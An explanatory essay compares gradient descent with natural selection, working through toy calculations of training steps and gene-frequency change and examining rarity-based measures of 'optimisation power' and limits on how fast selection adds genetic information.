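# Is a trained predictive model more optimised than the products of evolution?

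## The claim, and the two processes it compares

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers inside it, of which the largest models have more than a trillion. These are set by a training procedure called gradient descent rather than by hand. It starts from random values and changes them a little at a time so that the predictions improve. In living things, mutation has supplied variants for nearly four billion years, and natural selection has favoured the ones that left more descendants. Both processes are optimisation in the broad sense that they move a system towards states that rank higher on some ordering, which is accuracy at predicting text for the model and reproductive success for organisms.

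The strong form of the claim, which some people hold, is that training is so much more powerful than evolution that a trained predictive model is the most optimised object known. The weak form is that gradient descent optimises harder than natural selection does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for something close to the weak form in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that selection among our hominid ancestors could pick up only a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent calculates, for every parameter, how a small change would have altered the predictions. In their view, a model learns far more from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes over a thousand generations.

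The weak form does not imply the strong one. A powerful process that runs for a few months could produce something less optimised than a weaker process that ran for four billion years. The strong form also compares the model with more than animals and plants, since a microchip or a chess engine is an object too. Neither form is true or false until someone says how to measure "more optimised". The candidate measures make sense only to a reader who knows how both processes work, so this section follows one step of each in numbers.

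### One step of gradient descent

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text a few characters long, such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a recent family of models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprise at the true next token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one given a probability of 1%. Training lowers the average surprise, which is called the loss.

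A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the loss fell sharply at first and then slowly, reaching about 1.7 after 7.1 trillion tokens. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, 1.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the actual next token.

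A toy model with two parameters is enough to show how the loss comes down. Suppose that only two tokens can come next, "rain" and "sun", and that the model takes account of a single feature of the text so far, the number $x$ of times the word "cloud" has occurred. Its parameters are $a$ and $b$. It computes a score $z = a + bx$ and gives "rain" the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Let both parameters start at 0, so that $p$ is 0.5 whatever the text. Suppose a passage contains "cloud" twice and the next token is "rain". The loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The gradient contains one slope for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased. The slope for $a$ is $p - 1$, which is −0.5, and the slope for $b$ is $x(p - 1)$, which is −1. Raising either parameter would therefore lower the loss, and raising $b$ would lower it twice as fast. A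 step of gradient descent multiplies each slope by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.1, $a$ goes to 0.05 and $b$ to 0.1. On the same passage, the score is now 0.25, the probability of "rain" is 0.562 and the loss is 0.576.

Both parameters moved at once, each by its own amount, and finding the direction took no trial and error. The same is true for a model with a trillion parameters, where a method called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. At either size, a gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current parameter values. Based on the slopes, the loss in the example should have fallen by 0.125, but it fell by 0.117 because slopes change as the parameters move.

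In practice, training averages the slopes over a large batch of text before changing any of the model's parameters. Instella-MoE used batches of 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 17 million tokens per step, for about 420,000 steps. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two models, the batch grew to 94.4 million tokens over a run of 33 trillion, so the run took at least 350,000 steps. The loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and DeepSeek's engineers had to roll the model back to an earlier state, a remedy that evolution lacks.

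### What happens after pretraining

All of this is pretraining, which produces a base model, a system that continues whatever text it is given. The models people use are then trained further. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* discusses the journalist Kelsey Piper's point that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make today's systems more than next-token predictors, and the objection that these are only extra layers on a prediction machine.

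In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, the answer is scored, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. The score may come from a test that code passes or fails, a human rater, or another model. DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It fine-tuned each specialist on selected examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single final model to match the specialists' outputs, which is called distillation. For tasks with no simple test, the model being trained also scored the answers, using written rubrics.

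Commercial pressure also shapes models. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes large-scale A/B tests, in which companies try out versions on their users and keep what brings them back. He still traces most of the supervision to the imitation of human text. But a model that has gone through these later stages differs from what training on the pretraining loss alone would produce, and it may even predict ordinary text worse than before. Strictly, then, "predictive model" refers to the base model, and evidence about how well optimised a base model is does not necessarily apply to the chatbot that a company builds from it.

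### One gene variant under selection

Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that matter. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and Arthur (2026) treats them as the standard recipe in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. When all three hold, the make-up of the population changes from one generation to the next. The process involves no goal or forecast.

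Take a gene variant whose carriers leave on average 1% more offspring than everyone else. In biologists' terms it has a fitness advantage, fitness being the expected number of offspring relative to the population average. If $f$ is the share of the population with the variant and $s$ is the advantage, here 0.01, the share grows in one generation by

$$\Delta f = \frac{s f (1-f)}{1 + s f}.$$

When 1% of the population has the variant, the formula gives a rise of a hundredth of a percentage point per generation. The rise is largest at 50%, where it is a quarter of a point, and becomes very small again near 100% because almost everyone already has the variant. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 920 generations, which is about 23,000 years for humans and less than three weeks for a bacterium that divides every half-hour.

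The formula leaves out chance. In a finite population, some individuals die childless for reasons unrelated to their genes, so gene frequencies change partly at random. This effect, called genetic drift, is strongest for new mutations because each starts as a single copy. If that copy leaves 1.01 copies on average, with ordinary random variation around the average, it has a 36% chance of leaving none in the first generation and about a 98% chance of its line eventually dying out. So even in a large population, most improvements of this size disappear before they can spread.

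Selection is less reliable in small populations. In a population of 100 with the variant at 50%, drift typically moves the share by five percentage points per generation, while selection moves it by a steady quarter of a point. By the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula, the better variant then takes over in only 73% of cases, and the worse one takes over in the rest. In a population of a million, drift moves the share by only a twentieth of a point, and the better variant almost always takes over. Holly Elmore, in *Genes did misalignment first*, compares a large population to high-resolution data. She says bacteria can purge even mildly harmful variants, while large animals, with their smaller populations, quickly lose only the most harmful. Training has sampling noise too, since a batch is only a sample of all text. Engineers can reduce that noise by using a bigger batch, as DeepSeek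 did during its run.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the strong form of the claim runs as follows.

1. Training adjusts every parameter at every step.
2. Feedback comes with every token.
3. The objective is single and fixed.
4. The steps are very many.
5. Therefore the result is more optimised than anything that evolved.

The premise that each training step adjusts every parameter is nearly right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, because each layer contains 384 specialised sub-networks and passes a given token to six of them, plus one that all tokens share. If the 94.4 million tokens in a batch are spread evenly, each specialised sub-network receives about 1.5 million. Each step therefore adjusts practically all the parameters, but adjusts most of them using under 2% of the batch's tokens.

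More importantly, gradient descent adjusts only the parameters. Engineers choose the 61 layers, the width of each and the wiring between them. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) contrasts this with biology, where selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar in a footnote to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. They write that selection can sometimes find deeper and more powerful tricks because it tries out whole alternative ways of building an organism, while gradient descent works within a fixed architecture.

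Pretraining gives a model feedback at every token, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro means 33 trillion corrections. A genome gets something closer to one noisy number per lifetime, the count of surviving offspring. Reinforcement learning gives feedback less often than pretraining, since a score may arrive only after thousands of tokens. But an animal's offspring count reflects everything its life demanded, from digestion to escape, while pretraining corrects a model only on what text reflects. Karpathy argues that animals face pressure towards general ability because failure at any one task can kill them, whereas a language model is not eliminated for miscounting the letters in a word. He uses this to explain why models' abilities are so uneven.

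Pretraining has less of a single objective than the premise assumes. DeepSeek's objective included an extra term for predicting more than one token ahead, weighted at 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 towards the end, and a small penalty for overloading some of the sub-networks. The engineers also lengthened the text sequences from 4,000 tokens to a million during training. People choose all of this, as well as the training text, which is why *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likens training to the work of a breeder who controls the animals' surroundings.

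Still, the contrast in the premise holds, because the model's training target is much steadier than evolution's. An organism's fitness depends on rivals that are also evolving, and on climates and habitats that change. Selection also doesn't always benefit the organism as a whole. Elmore describes a cluster of mouse genes, the t haplotype, which in effect poisons sperm that lack it. The cluster spreads even though the sperm carrying it swim badly. It is less obvious that a steady target produces a more optimised product, because a lineage competing with evolving rivals has to keep improving just to hold its place.

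The premise about the number of steps is the weakest of the four. A training run of 350,000 steps is short compared with the number of generations in evolution. Humans have had about 350,000 generations since their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, bacteria in a flask could have that many in twenty years, and a line of microbes that divided only once a day would have had more than a trillion since life began. Counting each token as a step brings training up to 33 trillion steps, but the parameters change only once per batch.

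Gradient descent and evolution may also differ in kind, not just in strength. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which they produce different outcomes for a reason other than speed. A network has two identical modules and a device that wrecks the output whenever the two disagree. A random mutation that alters one module breaks the network, so mutation and selection tend to leave both alone. Gradient descent computes the same slope for both modules because they are identical, so it can change them together without setting off the device.

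### Five meanings of "more optimised"

Even with every premise granted, the conclusion follows only on some readings of "more optimised". There are at least five.

- A rarer result: fewer of the possible outcomes would have been as good or better.
- More information stored: the process has written more into its product.
- A stronger search per step: each step or trial brings a larger improvement.
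- More total search: the process has spent more steps, trials or computation.
- A smaller gap to the best possible: little room for improvement remains, under stated limits.

Two commuters show how these can differ. Anna lives in a small town, and her drive to work has four junctions with two choices at each, so there are 16 routes. She tries a different one each morning, with only a watch to time the drive to the minute, and after 16 mornings settles on the fastest. Ben lives in a city and passes 20 such junctions, which makes about a million routes. His navigation system shows him after each drive which turns slowed him down, and he changes several at once. After five mornings he settles on a route faster than all but one in a thousand, although the best would be another five minutes faster. In the table, a bit is one halving of the possibilities, so finding the best of 16 routes counts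 as four bits and finding one in the best thousandth counts as about ten.

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the result | 4 bits | about 10 bits |
| Information stored | 16 travel times, roughly 96 bits | 20 turns, 20 bits |
| Improvement per trial | 0.25 bits a morning | 2 bits a morning |
| Total search | 16 mornings | 5 mornings |
| Gap to the best possible | none | 5 minutes |

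Ben's commute is more optimised if we measure by rarity or by improvement per trial, and Anna's is more optimised by the other three measures. Beyond these five measures, there is no fact about who optimised more.

Writers on AI and evolution switch between these meanings, sometimes using the same term for more than one. Yudkowsky has used "optimisation power" to mean how rare a result is. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, uses it to mean an amount of search in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He discusses training set-ups that devote billions of times more search to an inner learner than to the outer process that shapes that learner. The If Anyone Builds It supplement compares a thousand batches with a thousand generations in terms of information.

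The argument for the strong form has the same problem. Adjusting every parameter and getting feedback on every token give reason to expect a strong search per step, and the number of steps affects the total amount of search. But these are facts about the process, while the strong form is a claim about the object it produces, and Anna's 16 mornings are likewise not part of her route. To support the strong form, a trained model would have to rank above the products of evolution in the rarity of the result, the information it holds or its closeness to the best possible. Each of these depends as much on the starting point and the difficulty of the task as on the strength of the search.

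## Measuring optimisation by how rare the result is

Rarity has the most exact definition of the five measures. Yudkowsky set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and it requires two things. One is an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a baseline distribution, which gives the probability that each outcome would have if no optimisation took place. To score an outcome $x$, add up the baseline probabilities of $x$ and of everything that ranks level with it or higher, then take minus the logarithm to base 2:

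$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome ranked at least as high as } x).$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely at the baseline, the probability of an outcome at least this good is a quarter, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good as it.

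The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the probabilities are tiny, such as the chance that randomly shuffling the letters in a book would produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. It also lets us add scores from unrelated tasks. A result in the top quarter on one task scores 2 bits, and a result in the top eighth on another scores 3. A random draw would do as well on both only one time in 32, which is 5 bits.

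In its guide *Optimization*, the research group Dovetail reserves the term "optimization power" for the bits gained per unit of time, and adds that researchers do not agree on what optimisation is. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offers the formula as a standard for judging rougher methods. In a few biological cases, though, experiments have come close to measuring the score directly.

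### The same formula in biology

Biologists had the formula first. Jack Szostak introduced it in 2003 under the name functional information, and he, Robert Hazen and colleagues developed it in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They start with all the possible configurations of a system, such as all the RNA strands of a given length, and choose a function, such as binding to a particular molecule. If a fraction $F(E)$ of the configurations performs the function at least as well as some level $E$, the functional information at that level is

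$$I(E) = -\log_2 F(E).$$

This is the rarity measure with performance as the ordering and with all configurations equally likely at the baseline.

Hazen and colleagues' simplest example is a ten-letter message that should bring the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and a misspelt version might too. They suppose that about 1,000 of the 26<sup>10</sup> possible strings would get a quick response. That is one string in 141 billion, or 37 bits, although they give the figure as 36.

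For proteins, the fraction has to come from an experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which organisms use 20 main kinds. Many proteins work by binding to ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Szostak made about 6 trillion random chains of 80 amino acids and looked for ones that bind to ATP. They kept each chain attached to the strand of RNA that encoded it, and repeatedly picked out the chains that stuck to ATP. They found four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein.

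Four out of 6 trillion is one in 1.5 trillion, or 40 bits. But a selection experiment can lose working proteins along the way, so the four survivors only set a minimum for how common such proteins are. In *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, Szostak puts the frequency at about one in 10<sup>11</sup>, which is 37 bits. Hitting one particular chain of 80 amino acids would score 346 bits, so binding ATP takes only about a tenth as many bits as fixing the whole sequence. The experiment selected only for binding, and a protein that also had to speed up a particular reaction inside a cell would presumably be rarer.

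The other well-known biological estimate concerns the genetic code, the table by which cells translate RNA into amino acids. Cells read RNA in three-letter words called codons. There are 64 codons, and several usually stand for the same amino acid. If a copying or reading error changes one letter, the cell may insert the wrong amino acid. This tends to do less damage if the wrong amino acid is chemically similar to the right one.

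In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst tested how well the natural table limits this damage. They kept the groups of codons intact and shuffled the amino acids among them a million times. For each shuffled table, they calculated how much a single-letter error changes an amino acid's polar requirement, a measure related to how it interacts with water. They gave more weight to the kinds of error that cells make more often. Only one of the million shuffled tables did better than the natural one, which gives the figure of about 20 bits.

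A frequency estimated from a single hit is very uncertain. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true share could be anywhere between one in 180,000 and one in 40 million, which gives a score of 17 to 25 bits. The score also depends on how errors are weighted. If all errors count equally, about one shuffled table in 10,000 beats the natural one, and the score drops to 13 bits.

Later researchers questioned what the figure means. Artem Novozhilov, Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin found in 2007 that a few swaps of amino acids would improve the natural code, and that similar swaps can make many random codes better than the natural one. A code can evidently be one in a million and still have room for improvement. In 2008, Steven Massey challenged the use of random codes as the baseline. He simulated codes that grew step by step, with each new amino acid taking codons close to those of a chemically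 similar one. Much of the error tolerance appeared without any selection for it. As a made-up example, if one in ten codes that grew this way were as good as the natural code, the natural code's score would be about 3 bits instead of 20.

### Choosing the baseline and the ordering

Massey's argument changes only the assumption about what the genetic code would have looked like without selection, and leaves the code and its error tolerance the same. A protein experiment shows the same dependence on the alternatives used for comparison. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains with Different Limited Sets* (2011) describes two libraries of random variants of a small protein module, the SH3 domain. At the random positions, one library used only codons beginning with A or G and the other used only codons beginning with C or U, so they drew on different sets of amino acids. The researchers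 selected for binding to the same short peptide in both. Modules that could bind it became more common within three rounds in the first library, but had not done so after five rounds in the second. Working modules were presumably much rarer in the second library, so the same function would score higher there.

Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimisation, gives a more extreme case in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). A rocket carries samples home from another planet. If the baseline makes the samples equally likely to be anywhere in the space around the two planets, their arrival on Earth is very improbable. It is less improbable if the baseline includes the energy in the rocket's fuel, and even less improbable if the baseline includes only paths that begin at the launch site. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective choice of baseline, and that assuming more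 about the system lowers the score.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that if you knew everything about the world, nothing would count as an optimiser, because nothing would surprise you. Altair replies that the baseline describes what to expect if there were no optimiser, whatever the observer knows. This answers the objection but doesn't settle what else to hold fixed when imagining the optimiser away. For a language model, the baseline could be a network with random weights or a simple table of word frequencies. For a human genome, it could be random DNA or the genomes of our ancestors mutating without selection. Measuring from random DNA includes everything evolution did before there were humans, while measuring from our ancestors' genomes includes only the most recent part.

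The measure depends just as much on the ordering. A protein that scores 37 bits for binding ATP may score almost nothing for binding another molecule, and if no configuration can perform a function, its functional information is undefined. The function doesn't have to involve life. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) applies the formula to sand dunes, with resistance to disturbance as the function.

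With this much freedom, anyone could give any result a high score by choosing the ordering afterwards. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and ranks the sequence that came up above all others, the result scores 30 bits even though nothing optimised it. Yudkowsky's remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to describe the ordering. Singling out one sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, which cancels the score. "As many heads as possible" is a short description however many tosses there are, so a long run of heads keeps most of its score. "Predict this text well" and "leave more descendants" are also short descriptions, provided we can refer to the text and the environment without describing them in full.

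### Rare results are not always good ones

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objects that Yudkowsky's score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits than the best human one but is only slightly better. Armstrong thinks such an AI would be nothing to fear.

One commenter imagines a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter concludes that the problem is easy to solve almost perfectly. This is a fair defence of the measure as a measure of rarity, but someone who knew only that one system scored 101 bits and another scored 1 could not tell that they performed almost equally well.

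The number of bits an improvement requires depends on the task. Hazen and colleagues report that for RNA strands that bind to GTP, a relative of ATP, making the binding ten times stronger took about 10 more bits, so the stronger binders were about a thousand times rarer. The number of bits required can also jump within a single task. Hazen and colleagues generated 10 million random programs for Avida, a virtual world populated by small computer programs, and counted how often each performed a certain logical operation. The number of programs that reached a given count usually fell smoothly as the count rose, but it dropped abruptly between 48 and 49 and again between 58 and 59. They attribute these drops to there being several distinct ways to do the task, each with its own maximum count, so a slightly higher count may require a different and much rarer design.

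A high score also doesn't imply that the search was difficult. Another commenter on Armstrong's post compares subtraction with the problem of making a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. Nobody knows a method for the second problem that is fast on every formula. But if the two problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator doing subtraction gets the same score in bits as a program that could solve any such formula. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader raised a similar objection by contrasting climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many. Yudkowsky replied that effort is a separate quantity that depends on the search method, and that what is hard for one kind of mind may be trivial for another.

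### The sorted list

The plainest problem with the measure is that bits accumulate with size. Take a list of a billion different numbers in random order and sort it from smallest to largest. A list of $n$ items has $n!$ possible arrangements and only one of them is fully sorted, so with all arrangements equally likely the sorted list scores

$$\log_2(n!) \approx n(\log_2 n - 1.44) = 10^9 \times (29.90 - 1.44) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits}.$$

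A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. If all sequences are equally likely at the baseline, even the best possible genome of that length could not score higher. The sorted list, which an ordinary computer can produce in minutes, scores over four times as much.

A trained model can also score lower than a sorted list. A sorted list of a trillion items scores 3.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. If each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 16 bits and all settings are equally likely, no setting can score more than 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. The more settings there are that predict text equally well, the further the trained model's score falls below that maximum.

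For this reason, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complains that the score seems to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. That slightly overstates the problem, because size adds bits only where the extra parts affect the ranking. Hazen and colleagues point out that a message beginning FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST would summon the fire brigade whatever letters followed. Adding a thousand random letters would make the message much longer, but working messages would be no rarer. In a sorted list, by contrast, every item has to be in the right place. A model may have many parameters that make little difference, so we can't infer its score from its size alone.

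Repetition also adds bits. Yudkowsky observes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, did their optimising once, whereas the program has to optimise in each new game. If we count the bits in its games, the total rises every time Deep Blue plays well, although the program stays the same.

The sorted list would score fewer bits if the baseline were the outputs of random programs rather than random arrangements. A sorting program is short, so its output would no longer be rare. Yudkowsky describes something like this when he explains why people are not impressed by a thousand solutions that all come from one obvious program. But this change would also lower a trained model's score, since a training program and a collection of text are enough to produce the model. Most of the remaining score would come from the information in the text, which people wrote before training began.

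### Attempts to repair the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first deals with luck by scoring an action by its expected bits, which are the average of the bits for each possible outcome, weighted by probability. Suppose that eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. An action with an even chance of the outcome worth 7, which scores 3 bits, or the outcome worth 4, which scores 1 bit, has an expected score of 2 bits. Getting the outcome worth 6 for certain also scores 2 bits. If the best outcome were worth a million instead of 7, the gamble would be far more attractive than the certain 6, but both would still score 2 bits.

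The obvious remedy is to use utilities, which are numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another. A sound measure should not depend on the zero or unit of these numbers, because both are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change any choice between gambles, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather.

One version that passes this test measures every utility $u$ from the worst outcome on the list, and asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached:

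$$\mathrm{OP}_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}{\sum_{\text{all } y} p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the baseline probability of outcome $y$. With the eight outcomes worth 0 to 7, the best and second best together account for 13/28 of the baseline's expected utility, so the second best scores 1.1 bits. But if the best outcome is worth a million, it accounts for almost all of the expected utility, so reaching it scores almost nothing, even though most people would want an outcome so much better than the rest to score the highest.

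*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects this version for another reason. Adding a terrible outcome to the list changes the score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. According to the post, such an addition can make the score as low as one likes. In the eight-outcome example, though, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score of the second best from 1.1 bits to 2.0, which is what it would score without utilities. Either way, an outcome that cannot happen should not change the score.

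The post also examines an approach by John Wentworth, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to $2^{u}$, where $u$ is its utility. An agent that maximises expected utility then also minimises the average number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code designed for those probabilities. Each extra unit of utility shortens an outcome's description by one bit, so the score does reflect how much better a result is. But the bits are now just utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits that separate two actions, although it changes no preference.

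Repairs of this kind achieve little, for a general reason. If a score averages over gambles in the ordinary way and always goes up when expected utility goes up, it must be expected utility itself, perhaps with a different zero and unit, so expressing it in bits adds nothing.

One way around this is to replace ordinary averaging with the smallest shift in probabilities, away from the baseline, that would make the expected result this good. The score is the size of that shift in bits. If heads is the good outcome, raising its chance from 50% to 75% scores about 0.19 bits per toss. This version can measure small changes in the odds, and it does not depend on the unit of utility. It still depends on the baseline and grows with size, since a thousand such tosses score about 190 bits.

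Altair does not use utilities. He argues in his draft that an agent needs them to choose between gambles, whereas measuring optimisation only requires knowing which of two states ranks higher. His main change is to subtract the score of the starting state from the score of the final state, and he calls the difference relative optimisation. For example, if three coins are ranked by number of heads, half of the possible results have at least two heads (1 bit) and one in eight has three (3 bits). Going from two heads to three is therefore worth 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and going back is worth −2.

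Subtracting the starting score is useful for comparing evolution with training, because both build on earlier optimisation. A company that fine-tunes an existing model gets credit only for its own improvement, and a new species gets no credit for the working cells it inherited. But the differences still depend on the baseline and do not measure how much better the end state is, so Armstrong's objection applies here too.

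### Comparing bits from different orderings

To decide whether a trained model is more optimised than an organism, we would have to compare bits gained by lowering loss with bits gained by raising fitness. The best reason to think we can is that a bit always means halving the probability. A score of 37 bits means that a random draw from the baseline would do as well about once in 137 billion tries, whether the draws are proteins or messages. Schools compare percentiles in history and mathematics for a similar reason.

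Bits also serve as evidence of an optimiser, and they do so in the same way for any subject. Yudkowsky points out that the score measures how surprising a result would be without an optimiser, so a high score is strong evidence of one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that the evidence also depends on how well an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser would have reached at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 bits is evidence that there was no optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

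But two results can be equally improbable without being equally optimised. The message to the fire brigade and the ATP-binding protein both score about 37 bits, yet a child could write the message in a few seconds, while Keefe and Szostak had to search trillions of proteins. Percentiles in two school subjects are comparable largely because the same pupils take both exams. No similar link exists between random networks and unselected genomes, and we could raise or lower either score by choosing a wider or narrower baseline.

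Measuring both loss and fitness in bits does not make them comparable either. Loss is already a logarithm, so lowering it by one bit on a token means doubling the probability of the right token. Biologists can also take the logarithm of fitness, so that one bit means twice as many offspring. But neither theory provides a way to work out how many extra offspring are equivalent to a better prediction.

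Defining "more optimised" as "less probable at its own baseline" is consistent, but it makes a sorted list of a billion numbers more optimised than a human genome. The definition also doesn't support the strong form of the claim, since a sorted list of a trillion numbers scores higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The case against comparing a model with an organism in bits is stronger. Bits can rank two results that share an ordering and a baseline, such as two RNA strands that bind GTP or two models of the same design tested on the same text. For a model and an organism, we can use bits only to compare how unlikely each result was under the baseline we chose for it.

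## How much information natural selection puts into a genome

For a genome, the most useful baseline is evolution without selection, in which genomes change only through mutation and genetic drift. Genetic information is the distance, in bits, between what that process would produce and what selection produces. Biologists have argued since the 1950s about how fast this information can build up, and their proposed limits range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation. Yudkowsky and Soares's "handful of bits" is near the low end. The simple arguments for a low limit leave out many of the effects of sex and chance in a real population.

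### The case for a speed limit

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out that replacing one gene variant with a better one costs deaths. While the better variant spreads, individuals without it must die young or fail to reproduce more often than the rest. Suppose that each individual has one copy of the gene, that the better variant starts with a share $f_0$ of the population, and that it has a small advantage $s$. When its share is $f$, these extra deaths amount to about $s(1-f)$ of the population per generation, and the share grows by about $sf(1-f)$. Over the whole replacement, the deaths add up to

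$$\int s(1-f)\,dt=\int_{f_0}^{1}\frac{df}{f}=\ln\frac{1}{f_0}$$

times the size of the population. The advantage $s$ drops out because a smaller advantage costs fewer deaths per generation over more generations. For a variant that starts in one individual in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population.

Haldane took 30 times the population as the typical number of deaths needed to replace one gene variant with another in organisms with two copies of each gene. If 10% of each generation dies this way, one replacement takes about 300 generations. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a personal essay that rejects such limits, connects Haldane's reasoning with the difficulty breeders have in selecting for many qualities at once.

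Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, calculated how many bits of genetic information selection adds for a given number of deaths. He defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would occur by chance. If a variant makes up one in 10,000 copies of a gene, a random draw would pick it with probability 1/10,000, so spreading it to the whole population adds log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or 13.3 bits. That replacement requires deaths equal to 9.2 times the population. The ratio is 1.44 bits per population's worth of deaths, whatever the variant's starting share. Kimura estimated that these deaths equal 0.199 of the population per generation, which corresponds to 0.29 bits. He calculated that at this rate animals have gained about 10<sup>8</sup> bits in the 500 million years since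 the start of the Cambrian.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit, which Worden first derived in 1995. He counts only the information that shows in observable traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and its descendants all have blue, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights around their average also gains one bit. If each mating pair has $n$ offspring on average, and two of them replace the parents, the long-term gain is at most about $\log_2(n/2)$ bits per generation, or two bits for a pair with eight offspring.

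All the traits of the species share this total. In 1995 Worden estimated it at typically a few bits per generation, with a small fraction of a bit for any one part of the body. He allows that evolution can exceed the limit in short bursts. For example, if moles lost their eyes through a single genetic switch but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could regain this complex organ in a few generations. But he expects such recoveries to be too rare to affect the long-term average.

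### How sex changes the calculation

The physicist David MacKay published a model with a very different result in 1999 and again in a 2003 textbook. A genome in his model is a string of $G$ positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, in line with Kimura. If parents also mix their genomes (recombination), the gain is of the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation.

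Suppose a genome has 10,000 positions, each either good or bad. Random genomes have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 40 more than the whole population. Their offspring inherit that higher average. Recombination restores most of the spread, because good positions from two parents can come together in one child. The next generation can therefore make a similar gain, and in a large enough population, nearly every position becomes good within a few hundred generations. Without recombination, offspring are copies of their parents and the spread shrinks each generation. Soon the whole population descends from the few best genomes, and further progress requires new mutations.

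For the sake of argument, Worden takes the human genome to be around 10<sup>8</sup> bits. MacKay's result would then allow about 10,000 bits per generation, which Worden considers absurd, mainly because MacKay assumes that fitness is a sum of separate contributions. Whether a protein folds correctly depends on the combination of its amino acids. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness is at least a product of the separate contributions. He argues that many details of an eye or a brain have to fit together before the organ works at all.

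Treating fitness as a product does not in itself undermine MacKay's model, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. As long as no factor is zero, ranking individuals by the product or by its logarithm selects the same fitter half. The objection is much stronger where one wrong part stops the whole from working, as can happen in a protein. MacKay's model therefore explains little about how evolution found its first working proteins.

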